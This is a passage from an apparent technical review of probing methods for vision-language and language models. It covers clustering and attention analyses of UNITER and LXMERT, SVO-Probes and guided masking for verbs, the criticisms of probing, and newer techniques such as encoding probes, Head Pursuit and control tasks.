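Researchers also use "probing" for methods that train no classifier. Some are test sets that use only the model's outputs. In *Winoground* (2022), the model must match two images with two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Of the models tested, only the large version of ViLLA got this example right, by a very thin margin. SVO-Probes, a test of subjects, verbs and objects, also uses only outputs. Other studies compute statistics from attention weights, such as the share of [CLS]'s attention that goes to words.

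| | What the researcher examines | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | An internal vector | The property is decodable from that vector |
| Output test set | Answers or matching scores | The model's behaviour distinguishes the cases |
| Attention statistic | Attention weights | One or more heads direct their weights in a certain pattern |

A probe might decode the door's position from a vector even though the same model answers the question wrongly. The survey *Vision-and-Language Pretraining* (2022) separates "output observation" from "intermediate measurement", but its examples of intermediate measurement include both attention weights and internal vectors. It helps to distinguish the weights from the vectors because the dispute over attention as explanation concerns only the weights.

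### Mixing of image and text in UNITER and LXMERT

In *Behind the Scene*, Cao, Gan and colleagues (2020) introduced VALUE, a set of probing tasks that *Beyond Image-Text Matching* (2024) describes as the first in-depth general analysis of vision-language transformers. They applied it to UNITER, a single-stream model, and LXMERT, a two-stream model, using pictures and captions from the Flickr30k Entities and Visual Genome datasets.

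Cao and colleagues tested how thoroughly the layers mix image and text. They used k-means, which groups nearby vectors, to divide the vectors of all words and image regions in an example into two clusters, and compared these clusters with the true division into words and regions. They measured the match with normalized mutual information, which is 1 if the two divisions coincide and 0 if they are unrelated, so a low value suggests mixing.

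On Flickr30k, the value for UNITER fell from 0.36 after the first layer to 0.20 after the last. It rose to 0.41 in the fourth layer and was still 0.38 in the eighth, so nearly all of the decline came in the last third of the model, although Cao and colleagues describe it as gradual. In LXMERT's five cross-modality layers, the value rose from 0.42 to 0.75 and then dropped to 0.43 in the last. The pattern was similar on Visual Genome, where the value fell from 0.25 to 0.16 in UNITER and rose from 0.43 to 0.78 in LXMERT before dropping to 0.57. Cao and colleagues suggest that LXMERT keeps words and regions apart because it has separate parameters for each, while UNITER uses the same ones for both.

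An untrained copy of UNITER, with random weights, scored 0.99 in every layer, so the mixing comes from training. Untrained LXMERT scored 0.56 throughout, so training brought words and regions closer together in some layers and moved them further apart in others.

Clustering finds the largest differences between vectors, which may not be the differences between modalities. If vectors for people differed more from vectors for scenery than word vectors did from region vectors, k-means would separate people from scenery. The measure would then be low even if a linear probe could still separate all the words from all the regions.

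### Attention heads in VALUE

Much of VALUE examines attention weights instead of internal vectors, so it belongs partly with the visualization methods in Vatsa and colleagues' classification, though VALUE's developers call all of it probing.

One of these measurements adds up the attention that [CLS] gives to words and to image regions in UNITER. Words received more than regions, especially in the middle layers. Training had reversed the balance, since in the untrained copy regions received 0.66 and words 0.28, as expected when regions outnumber words. Cao and colleagues conclude that text matters more than the image for the model's decisions. They extend this conclusion to two-stream models in their summary, but they made this measurement only on UNITER. A large attention weight is also weak evidence of what a model relied on.

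They also looked for heads that carry information from words to image regions. A head counted as an image-to-text head for a given example if more than half of at least one region's attention went to words. Individual heads met this criterion in 0 to 92 percent of examples, and only 15 percent of UNITER's 144 heads met it in more than half of them. Few heads met the criterion often even though one region out of several dozen is enough, so this kind of attention is concentrated in a small group of heads.

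Another task tested whether heads link a phrase to the region it describes, such as "a brown dog" to the dog in the picture. For animals, head 12 in layer 9 of UNITER gave an average weight of 0.285 from the region to the right phrase. The highest average for any head with a random phrase was 0.139. For people, the figures were 0.165 and 0.106. Attention from phrases to regions was weaker, and for clothing it was no stronger than for random regions. Even the best heads gave the correct pair the most weight in only 59 percent of cases for instruments, 53 percent for animals, 33 percent for people and 23 percent for body parts.

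### Probes for phrases and regions

Perhaps several heads together hold what no single head does. Cao and colleagues therefore trained one probe on the attention weights of all heads and another on the internal vectors. For a phrase with vector $e_i$ and a region with vector $e_j$, the vector probe gives label *c* the score

$$s_c = w_c^{\top}\left(A e_i \odot B e_j\right)$$

where *A*, *B* and $w_c$ are learned. Cao and colleagues call this probe linear, but it multiplies two learned transformations, each with almost 590,000 numbers, and so it can learn to match phrases with regions by itself.

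The probes' task was to predict whether a phrase and a region matched, and to classify matching pairs into eight types, such as people, animals or vehicles. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Input to the probe | Do they belong together? | Which type? |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 12.5 |
| Attention, untrained UNITER | 50.0 | 58.0 |
| Attention, UNITER | 52.0 | 75.1 |
| Vectors, UNITER's best layer | 59.1 | 94.3 |
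| Attention, untrained LXMERT | 50.0 | 66.0 |
| Attention, LXMERT | 53.7 | 54.5 |
| Vectors, LXMERT's best layer | 53.7 | 93.4 |

A probe can score above 93 percent, compared with 12.5 percent, without matching image and text. As Cao and colleagues acknowledge, the phrase "a guard with a white hat" already reveals that the region shows a person. The untrained copies reached 58 and 66 percent, and LXMERT's attention weights were less informative after training than before. Only the other task requires matching, and no probe reached 60 percent on it. These results poorly support the conclusion that both models capture the alignment of image and text well.

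### Relations between objects

Cao and colleagues then used the same kinds of probe to test intra-modality interaction within the image. The probes predicted whether two image regions were related, and which of about 30 relations, such as "wearing" or "holds", connected them. Individual heads seemed to respond to such relations. Head 1 in layer 10 of UNITER gave an average weight of 0.311 between regions connected by "wearing", compared with at most 0.049 for random pairs.

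Cao and colleagues added comparisons to the vector probes, using the object detector's original features and the same pictures with unrelated captions. In these probes, LXMERT's layers 1 to 5 process only the image, and layer 6 is the first in which regions attend to words.

| Input to the probe | Are they related? (%) | Which relation? (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector's features | 77.0 | 36.4 |
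| UNITER, layer 11, correct caption | 86.2 | 56.6 |
| UNITER, layer 11, unrelated caption | 73.8 | 36.7 |
| LXMERT, layer 5 | 74.8 | 36.5 |
| LXMERT, layer 6, correct caption | 87.0 | 67.8 |
| LXMERT, layer 6, unrelated caption | 87.0 | 13.2 |

Without the correct caption, neither model identified the relation better than the detector did. The short captions in Visual Genome often state the relation, as in "man wearing a hat", so the probe probably decoded "wearing" from information the caption added to the vectors of the man and the hat. If so, the experiment is better evidence of inter-modality interaction than of knowledge about relations between objects. The jump between LXMERT's layers 5 and 6 fits this reading. So does the fall to 13.2 percent with an unrelated caption, which suggests that the wrong words displaced useful image information. This reading doesn't explain why LXMERT could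 still tell related from unrelated regions 87 percent of the time with the wrong caption.

### Language without a picture

Cao and colleagues also used nine established language tasks, with text as the only input, to test what UNITER and LXMERT encode about sentences. BERT, a text-only transformer included for comparison, scored best on all nine tasks and LXMERT scored worst. For example, when detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, BERT scored 87.0 percent, UNITER 81.6 and LXMERT 64.9. UNITER started training from BERT's weights but LXMERT's language layers did not, which may explain part of the gap between the two models. The best layer for decoding depended on the property. In UNITER, it was layer 2 for sentence length, layer 10 for swapped words and layer 11 for the tense of the main verb.

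Training with images may help more with language about how things look. In *Is BERT Blind?*, Alper, Fiman and Averbuch-Elor (2023) tested this without training a probe. They gave BERT a sentence such as "A picture of a [blank] banana" and took the colour with the highest predicted probability. CLIP can't fill in blanks, so they computed its vector for the sentence with a placeholder, then with each colour in turn, and chose the colour whose vector was most similar to the placeholder version. They call this comparison Stroop probing, after the Stroop effect, in which people are slow to name the ink colour of a word like "red" printed in blue.

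Alper and colleagues tested models on a list of 52 words with typical colours. CLIP's text encoder chose the correct colour 80.0 percent of the time and LXMERT 43.1 percent, compared with 35.3 percent for BERT. VisualBERT did worse than BERT, at 31.4 percent. BERT scored higher than all three other models at judging whether one sentence follows from another. These comparisons use the best of many sentence templates for each model, so they estimate the most that the method can extract.

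### Objects, counts and altered captions

Dahlgren Lindström, Bensch and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Multimodal Embeddings for Linguistic Properties*, studied simpler models with separate encoders for images and text and no layers to combine them. They trained probes on the image vector, on the text vector, and on the two joined end to end. The probes had three tasks, built from the MS-COCO collection of captioned photographs:

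- Name the one category of object that the photograph contains, out of 80.
- Assign the number of objects in the photograph to one of six ranges, from 0–5 to 30 or more.
- Decide whether someone has replaced a central word in the caption, as in "A checker holding a flowered umbrella and petting a yak", where the original had "child".

The table gives accuracy in percent for VSE++, one of the three models they tested, and for BERT.

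| Input and probe | Category | Number | Altered caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | not reported | 60.5 | 50.2 |
| VSE++ image, linear | 76.8 | 61.3 | 50.6 |
| VSE++ text, linear | 86.3 | 61.0 | 71.0 |
| VSE++ image and text, linear | 90.1 | 64.1 | 71.3 |
| BERT text, linear | 36.5 | 59.9 | 76.8 |
| BERT text, neural network | 87.8 | 62.2 | 81.6 |

Joining the vectors improved the naming of objects for all three models, by 3.8 to 11.9 percentage points over the better single vector. Image and text therefore held complementary information. This isn't evidence of an interaction, because a linear probe on the joined vectors *t* and *v* only adds two separate scores:

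$$W\begin{pmatrix} t \\ v \end{pmatrix} + b = W_t t + W_v v + b$$

For the same reason, a linear probe can't check whether a caption's words fit the photograph, which would require comparing *t* with *v*. The neural-network probe could in principle, but the image improved its detection of altered captions by at most 1.3 points. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues think the altered captions were detectable from their odd language, which would make this largely a test of text. BERT did best on it even though they had used BERT to choose the most plausible replacements.

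On object categories, BERT scored 36.5 percent with a linear probe and 87.8 percent with a neural network. Either BERT's vectors encode the categories in a form that a linear probe can't separate, or the neural network learned much of the task itself. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues favour the second explanation, so they recommend linear probes and control tasks that use random labels.

Counting was hard for every model. The best probe reached 68.3 percent, only about eight points above always giving the most common answer. Accuracy was above 90 percent for photographs with up to five objects but 3 to 15 percent for those with 24 to 29. Part of the difficulty lies in the labels, since the same photograph can be counted as dozens of sheep or as one herd. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues warn that low accuracy is generally harder to interpret than high accuracy, because either the vector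 may lack the information or the probe may be unsuitable for finding it.

### Colour, size and position

Salin, Farah and colleagues (2022), in *Are Vision-Language Transformers Learning Multimodal Representations?*, built datasets to prevent models from succeeding through language patterns alone, such as by guessing that an elephant is large. In slides on the project, *Sondage des représentations Vision-Langage*, Farah (2021) describes applying linear probes to the vectors of pre-trained and fine-tuned models, with mismatched images and texts as a check. BERT and two image-only models, ResNet and ViT, served as references.

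The models combined image and text well for colour. They could also detect small differences between an image and a caption altered to mislead them. But they seemed to rely on regularities in the text for the position and size of objects. Fine-tuning a model on a task that needs both modalities, such as answering questions about images, didn't necessarily improve its multimodal ability.

Farah suggests that the object detector supplying the image regions may limit these models. The training objective may also limit them. Rösch and Libovický (2022), in *Probing the Role of Positional Information in Vision-Language Models*, point out that LXMERT's pre-training includes no task about position. The model receives the coordinates of each object but never has to predict them.

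*Can VLMs Actually See and Read?* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such studies, reports that models often rely more on text than on images and struggle with counting, size and position. In a 2021 counting experiment by Parcalabescu and others, for instance, a model answered "two" 51 percent of the time. In a 2022 study of models that navigate from spoken-style instructions and images, hiding the words sharply reduced performance, while hiding all the image tokens did not. Sim and colleagues propose that vision-language models struggle to encode fine detail at all. Most of this evidence comes from the models' outputs, though, and a model can encode a detail without using it in its answer.

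### Probes on generative models

Recent results from probing the internal activations of generative models are evidence against that proposal for most properties. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B. They used 2,400 computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple objects, plus noisy versions of each, and asked questions such as "Is there a yellow sphere in the image? Reply in one word". They then trained linear probes on the residual stream from which the model computes the first token of its answer, and reported results from the best layer. They kept all questions about a scene in the same data split, so the probes were tested on new scenes. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the per-label accuracies, in percent.

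| Property of the object in question | Guessing | Qwen3-VL | LLaVA | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 33 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Size | 50 | 89 | 85 | 83 |
| Colour | 12 | 85 | 81 | 78 |
| Material | 50 | 84 | 80 | 78 |
| Position in a 3 × 3 grid | 11 | 37 | 30 | 28 |

The perfect score for shape is the least informative, because every question names the shape and the probe could have decoded it from the words. Many questions also mention the colour. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore analysed named and unnamed properties separately, using the model's output scores for possible next words. Unnamed properties could also be decoded from these scores, though less accurately.

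The residual stream also held information about objects the question wasn't about. In Qwen3-VL, a probe estimated the number of these other objects with an average error of 0.60, compared with 2.00 for the baseline. Probe accuracy for their colours, shapes, sizes and materials ranged from 65 to 87 percent, where guessing gives 50 percent. Fedzechkina and colleagues describe all these results as near the ceiling, which overstates the lower ones. On ordinary photographs from MS-COCO, probes detected whether a person was present with 93 to 94 percent accuracy, even though the question was about something else.

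Much of this information persists to the end of the computation. A probe given only the scores for "Yes" and "No" could identify the object's colour in Qwen3-VL just 14 percent of the time, close to guessing. With a few dozen of the highest word scores, it reached 84 percent, almost as high as with the residual stream. The colour of a sphere that is present makes no difference to the correct answer, "yes", so a probe can accurately decode a property at a point where the model does not need it.

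Position remains the exception, with accuracy about three times the guessing rate in the artificial scenes and 44 to 50 percent in photographs. These models use image patches instead of detected objects, so the object detector that Farah suspected can't be the whole explanation. The models may still encode position despite the low scores, because the probes examined only the place where the answer begins. A model can probably answer a yes-or-no question about a yellow sphere without copying the sphere's position there from the image tokens.

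## Why are probes called restrictive, and is the charge fair?

The critics who call probing restrictive have several different objections.

### The charges

Vatsa and colleagues object that probing tasks are very specific and therefore hard to generalize, and that researchers must design them carefully to get relevant results. They add that some tasks need an extra classifier and so work only with selected models. Aflalo and colleagues, who built the visualization tool VL-InterpreT, object that researchers have to train classifiers and define a task for every property. They also note that most earlier probing studies needed images with captions, so their methods suit question-answering models poorly.

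Sun, An and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write that probing tasks "often lack the granularity needed for deeper insights". Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, makes the more basic point that a researcher has to choose the property to probe for in advance, which usually ties the work to existing labelled datasets, often only in English.

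The early datasets required captions, but Fedzechkina and colleagues have since probed models while they answered questions. The complaint about granularity applies to some tests more than others. Sun and colleagues cite VALUE as an example of probing, but VALUE examined each of UNITER's 144 attention heads separately, which is finer than a relevance map that merges them. Probes can also help locate a fault. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained probes on features from the image encoder, the connecting projection and the language model's output, then compared the probes' results with the model's answers to find which part was at fault.

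Tests that add a classifier work with more models than tests that rely on a model's own outputs, because the classifier needs only the model's internal vectors. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) applies the same kind of probe to 14 image encoders. Some output-based tests require an output trained to judge whether an image and a sentence match, and others a model trained to fill in hidden words.

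The charges about careful design and poor generalization are more serious, and two studies of verbs show why.

### SVO-Probes

*Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding* (Hendricks and Nematzadeh, 2021) tests whether models understand verbs or rely on nouns. It introduces SVO-Probes, a set of over 48,000 image-sentence pairs with 421 verbs. For example, a sentence about a girl lying on grass is paired with a photograph that fits it and with others that each differ in one element: the subject (a puppy lying on grass), the verb (a girl sitting on grass) or the object (a girl lying on a beach).

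Building the set took a lot of work, as Aflalo and colleagues would expect. Hendricks and Nematzadeh took combinations of subject, verb and object from Conceptual Captions, a large collection of captioned web images, and searched the web for new photographs of each. Crowdworkers then checked that the photographs showed all three elements (58 percent passed), wrote the sentences (86 percent passed), and confirmed that the non-matching photographs didn't match (68 percent passed).

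The test uses the model's own matching output, without further training. A score of at least 0.5 counts as "match". The table gives accuracy in percent for the main model, which closely follows ViLBERT. The average weights matching and non-matching pairs equally, so guessing would score 50.

| What differs in the wrong photograph | Matching pairs accepted | Non-matching pairs rejected | Average |
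|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 94.4 | 39.5 | 67.0 |
| Verb | 93.8 | 27.8 | 60.8 |
| Object | 94.4 | 52.4 | 73.4 |

Verbs were also the hardest element for the other six versions of the model that Hendricks and Nematzadeh tested, and the order of difficulty didn't depend on how often a combination occurred in the training data. They concluded that these models fail more often when a task requires understanding the verb.

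The model accepted 72 percent of the photographs with the wrong verb. It may not have recognized the action, or it may have learned to accept any roughly related image and caption. Web captions often describe their images loosely, so Hendricks and Nematzadeh also trained the model on MS-COCO, a smaller collection with captions written by people. This version rejected 55.5 percent of the wrong-verb photographs, about twice as many as before, but accepted fewer of the matching pairs overall (75.2 percent instead of 93.8). Much of the low score therefore reflects the model's threshold for a match. Verbs were still harder than subjects (66.0 percent rejected) and objects (73.4), so the evidence that verbs are hardest is stronger than the evidence for how poorly the model handles them.

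Later models do much better. *DisCoCLIP* (2025) reports that BLIP (2022) reached 88.6 percent on verbs, 91.9 on subjects and 96.4 on objects. But scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Discovering Meaningful Units with Visually Grounded Semantics from Image Captions* (2025), for example, ranks pairs by similarity instead of applying a threshold. Hendricks and Nematzadeh had rejected ranking because a model would pass even if it gave the right photograph 0.91 and the wrong one 0.90.

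BLIP did well on one test of subjects, verbs and objects but poorly on SVO-Swap, a related test that *DisCoCLIP* introduced. This supports the charge that probing results are hard to generalize.

### Guided masking

*Beyond Image-Text Matching* reaches a more favourable conclusion from the same data. Its method, guided masking, uses only the matching pairs. It hides the verb, as in "A person [blank] on a trail", and the model predicts the missing word from the picture and the rest of the sentence. The answer counts as correct if the original verb, in any grammatical form, is among the five most probable words. Using five words allows for near-synonyms such as "running" and "jogging".

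The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the full image, with the person or thing performing the action removed (along with any overlapping regions), and with no image. BERT, which reads only text, scored 36.1 percent.

| Model | Full image | Subject hidden | Whole image hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 73.9 | 71.5 | 62.9 |
| LXMERT | 74.6 | 71.6 | 59.6 |
| UNITER | 74.4 | 72.2 | 62.5 |
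| VisualBERT | 74.3 | 72.2 | 59.9 |

The paper rounds the first column up to "more than 75%" and concludes that these models understand verbs better than earlier work had found. The last column weakens this conclusion considerably, because the models still found the verb about 60 percent of the time without any picture. Most of their success therefore doesn't require seeing the action. Their lead over BERT in this condition probably comes from training on captions, especially since SVO-Probes takes its word combinations from Conceptual Captions.

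Words alone were not enough to identify the verb in 37 to 40 percent of the captions. Adding the picture reduced that shortfall by about a third, or 11 to 15 percentage points. This is a minimum for how much visual information the models can use, because in many other captions the picture and the words may each be enough to identify the verb.

On a second dataset, V-COCO, accuracy was higher, at 80 to 81 percent, but the picture added only 5 to 9 points. The captions were richer, and BERT alone reached 58.5 percent. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to how much the picture contributes. *MASS* (2025) tackles the same problem by correcting a model's word probabilities for language bias before using them to match images with captions, and reports a clear improvement on the verb part of SVO-Probes.

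The two studies of verbs also set different tasks. If the model's five most probable words for a girl on grass include both "sit" and "lie", guided masking counts the answer as correct whether she is sitting or lying down. SVO-Probes requires the model to tell the two apart, so a model could do well on one task and badly on the other. Another test could show the model a photograph of each pose with the verb hidden, and check whether "lie" becomes more probable for the girl who is lying down. This would test the distinction without depending on the threshold for a match.

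Part of the apparent conflict comes from how the papers calculate averages. *Beyond Image-Text Matching* also repeated the matching test on its four models and reports averages of 45 to 47 percent, below random guessing. These figures count every pair equally, and about two thirds of the pairs don't match. If matching and non-matching pairs get equal weight, as in Hendricks and Nematzadeh's work, the same results average 57 to 59 percent. Hiding the whole image raised the reported average for three of the four models, which the paper treats as a flaw of matching tests. With equal weight for the two kinds of pairs, hiding the image lowers the average for all four models, to between 51 and 54 percent.

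The charge that probing tasks need careful design is fair, because changing the threshold, the number of allowed answers or the weighting was enough to turn a poor result into a good one or the reverse. Both papers also draw general conclusions about verb understanding from tests that measure something narrower.

### The case for narrow tests

The disagreement over verbs could be traced because both studies published numbers for well-defined tasks. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) recommend this approach in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They ask researchers to state specific hypotheses that a result could refute, quantify them where possible, be wary of the appeal of visualizations, and compare any single examples they show with other samples. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) takes up their criticism that attention heat maps often describe a model's behaviour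 without making a testable claim about its mechanism.

The rejection rate for wrong verbs was 27.8 percent. A rate of 90 percent would have refuted the idea that models rely on nouns. A heat map that highlights the girl on the grass, however, is compatible with almost any account of how the model handles verbs. Researchers can make heat maps testable with deletion tests, but choosing a measure and a baseline for those tests also takes careful design.

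Low probe scores remain hard to interpret, as Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues warned. For example, *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* averages the vectors of all patches in each image before training its probes. A score no better than with shuffled labels may therefore only mean that averaging removed the relevant detail.

A narrow test also lets researchers compare models. Hendricks and Nematzadeh found that their model scored 69.5 percent overall on SVO-Probes when trained without the task of reconstructing hidden image regions, and 64.3 percent when trained with it. The two versions were almost equally good at finding the image that fits a caption, so the usual benchmark would not have shown the difference. Ranking models this way from heat maps would require some further measure.

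Sometimes it is enough to know whether information is present. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) give the example of private data in *Beyond Decodability*. Their probe identified the speaker from the internal vectors of wav2vec2, a speech model, with 94.5 percent balanced accuracy. Anyone who stores or shares such vectors needs to know this, even if the model never uses the speaker's identity. The same would apply to vectors computed from photographs of people.

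Heat maps are also narrow, because each explains one output for one input. *Beyond Image-Text Matching* points out that it isn't feasible to check by hand whether relevance maps highlight the verb in a dataset of more than 10,000 images.

Heat maps have a clear advantage in that researchers don't have to decide beforehand what to look for. A map can draw attention to a mirror or a patch of white feathers that no researcher had thought to label. This makes Belinkov's objection the hardest to answer. He concludes that probing classifiers are mainly useful when researchers already expect certain properties to matter. Three recent methods try to loosen this restriction in different ways.

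### Reconstructing vectors from many properties

The encoding probe of Shen and colleagues reverses the usual direction and predicts a vector from many properties at once, using linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. They measure how much of the variation in the vectors remains unexplained:

$$\text{UV} = \frac{\text{SS}_{\text{res}}}{\text{SS}_{\text{tot}}}$$

The unexplained share is the sum of the squared reconstruction errors on held-out data divided by the total squared variation of the vectors around their average. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one that is no better than always predicting the average vector. A property's contribution is how much this share rises when the regression is fitted again without that property.

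Suppose the colour, size and position of the door together leave 0.40 of the variation unexplained. If the unexplained share rises to 0.55 without colour and to 0.43 without position, colour contributes 0.15 and position 0.03. Two ordinary probes might decode both colour and position with 90 percent accuracy, in which case their scores would not show this difference.

The method also helps separate properties that often occur together. A probe might seem to decode "yellow" when it is really recognizing bananas. If the regression already includes object type, adding colour improves the reconstruction only to the extent that colour provides information that object type doesn't. When two properties overlap almost completely, removing either one changes little, so Shen and colleagues also removed them in pairs.

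In a version of wav2vec2 trained to identify speakers, removing speaker identity from the regression left almost all the variation in the top layers unexplained. Removing speech sounds made hardly any difference, even though an ordinary probe could still decode them from those layers. In BERT, grammatical features improved the reconstruction even when the regression already included the words, so grammar is decodable from BERT for reasons beyond its correlation with particular words.

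The encoding probe makes properties comparable, but someone still has to list them, and the probe can't attribute anything to a property left off the list. Shen and colleagues also warn that a property described with more numbers, or in richer detail, can appear to contribute more. They tested text and speech models, so it remains open how well the method would separate image from text information in a vision-language transformer.

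### Finding out what attention heads specialize in

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, start from a component and look for the property. To predict the next token, a generative model compares its final internal vector with an output vector for each token in its vocabulary. Head Pursuit uses these output vectors as a dictionary to describe what an attention head adds to the residual stream.

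The method collects a head's output for many examples and picks the token *w* whose output vector $d_w$ lines up best with all of them together:

$$w^* = \arg\max_w \sum_n \left| d_w \cdot r_n \right|$$

Here $r_n$ is the part of the head's output for example *n* that the tokens chosen so far don't explain. At first this is the whole output. After each choice, the method fits the best combination of the chosen vectors, subtracts it and repeats the search. In the text model Mistral-7B, the first five tokens for one head were "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February", without anyone having to suggest months beforehand.

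To find heads for a property such as colour, Basile and colleagues restrict the dictionary to colour words and rank the heads by how much of their variation these words explain. They tested the ranking on LLaVA-NeXT-7B by reversing the sign of the selected heads' outputs while the model wrote captions. Reversing 16 heads removed almost all colour words. One caption, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater", lost only the word "pink". The captions' similarity to human-written ones stayed above 80 percent of its original level. Multiplying the outputs of 32 selected heads by five raised the number of colour words by more than 60 percent.

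Basile and colleagues also tested ten random sets of other heads from the same layers, which had much weaker effects. In image classification, the heads they selected for handwritten digits overlapped considerably with those for photographed house numbers, although the images look different. These interventions are much stronger evidence of specialization than a list of words.

The dictionary still restricts the method, because a head can only be described in terms that the model's vocabulary contains. Basile and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete or noisy word lists can bias the selection. For images, they also average each head's output over all patches, which discards information about where things are in the picture. The method is therefore better suited to finding heads for colours or numbers than heads that track where the door is in the room.

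### Predicting where a property is decodable

A probe for a well-chosen property can still fail if it is applied to the wrong layer or token, and training one for every combination of layer and token takes a lot of compute. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) propose a way to choose promising layers and tokens without labels or trained probes. Their method builds on the Jacobian lens, or J-Lens, an existing technique that translates an internal vector into probabilities for words the model is disposed to produce.

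The translation uses a matrix $\bar{J}_\ell$ that describes how, on average, small changes to a vector in layer ℓ affect the final layer. Multiplying a vector *h* by this matrix and then by the model's output matrix $W_U$ gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. For a property with a set of related tokens *V*, Dimofte and colleagues define "loudness" as

$$\text{loudness}(h) = \log \sum_{v \in V} \text{softmax}\left(W_U \bar{J}_\ell h\right)_v$$

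If the lens gives "left" a probability of 0.03, "right" 0.02 and "up" 0.01, and these are the only tokens in the set, the loudness is log 0.06, or about −2.8.

They tested the method on two language models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which reasoned in writing about how to move through a small text maze. Linear probes predicted which of four directions the model would choose if it had to answer at a given point in its reasoning, so guessing would score 25 percent. For GPT-OSS-20B, a probe trained on random positions in the reasoning scored 65.5 percent on other random positions and 75.1 percent on the loudest ones. For Qwen3.6, the scores were 34.7 and 43.2 percent.

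Accuracy still rose with loudness after Dimofte and colleagues removed words such as "left" and "right" and the two tokens on either side, which suggests the result doesn't arise simply because the model writes those words at the loudest positions. The loudness of words about the maze's layout didn't predict how well the direction could be decoded, so the measure responds to the chosen property. However, it doesn't replace the probe, since the lens itself scored 26.6 percent for GPT-OSS-20B and 33.2 percent for Qwen3.6 when used to predict the direction.

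Loudness was less useful for choosing a layer. For GPT-OSS-20B, the loudest layer was slightly worse than the best one, and choosing it didn't clearly improve on taking a middle layer. A second experiment, on decoding the contents of the maze's cells, was inconclusive because the probes did poorly everywhere.

The method still requires researchers to choose a property in advance and a set of words for it, which was 446 tokens for direction in GPT-OSS-20B. But it could help with the low scores for position in vision-language models by suggesting other tokens to probe besides the one where the answer begins. Its success with direction is encouraging, though both models read the maze as text. An image patch may hold the door's position in a form that the lens doesn't translate into words such as "left" or "right".

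## Does a high probe score mean the model uses the information?

A model with a two-number vector is enough to show that it doesn't. Suppose the vector from which the model computes its answer about the door is $(x_1, x_2)$. The first number is positive if the door is to the right of the bed and negative if it is to the left. The second is positive if the door is brown and negative if it is white. The score for "right" is

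$$s = 3x_1$$

and the model answers "right" if the score is positive and "left" if it is negative. A linear probe with weights 0 and 1 gets the door's colour right every time. Yet the gradient of the score with respect to $x_2$ is zero, and no change to $x_2$ can alter the answer. The colour is perfectly decodable, and the model doesn't use it.

The reverse can happen too. Suppose some questions ask whether the door is to the right of the bed, and others ask whether it is to the left. Let $x_1$ be 1 for a door on the right and −1 for a door on the left, and let $x_2$ be 1 if the question contains "right" and −1 if it contains "left". The correct answer is "yes" when $x_1 = x_2$, so a model can compute its score for "yes" as $x_1x_2$. This is a form of exclusive-or, the logical operation that tests whether two values differ.

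A linear probe for the correct answer computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$. Its scores for the two "yes" cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to $2b$, and so do its scores for the two "no" cases. The probe can't get all four right, because the first sum would have to be positive and the second negative. If the four cases are equally common, training sets all the weights to zero and the probe does no better than guessing. But the model's answer depends on both numbers, and the gradient, $(x_2, x_1)$, is never zero.

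A probe with a hidden layer can solve the problem, for example by computing $|x_1 + x_2|$, which is 2 if the numbers are equal and 0 if they aren't. But the vector holds only the two separate numbers, so the probe has to combine them. Its success doesn't show whether the model combines them too.

### Control tasks and selectivity

To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a second task with meaningless labels. The real task was to find each word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from the vectors of ELMo, a recurrent language model. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. Grammar is no help with such labels, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. A probe's selectivity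 is the difference between its two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large neural network scores only 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task but more than 20 points higher on the meaningless one, so its high score on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, a common way to restrain a probe by switching off random units during training, didn't help here (4.1). Simple probes are not always sufficient, though. A neural network reached 92.3 percent at finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, while a simpler probe reached only 89.0.

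Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes scored 97.2 percent on ELMo's first layer, 96.6 on its second and 96.3 on an untrained version. The second layer scored only slightly above the untrained version but had the highest selectivity, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained version. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognizing the word itself.

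A control task has to test for the specific shortcut a probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal vectors from a model's written reasoning would recover the correct answer when copied into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing a vector's position. The paper therefore shuffled the labels among vectors from the same position. On a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1, probes with the real labels still scored higher than those with shuffled labels, by an average of 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model. In the door example, a comparable control would shuffle "left" and "right" among photographs of similarly furnished rooms, because the furniture may suggest where the door is.

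### Simple or powerful probes

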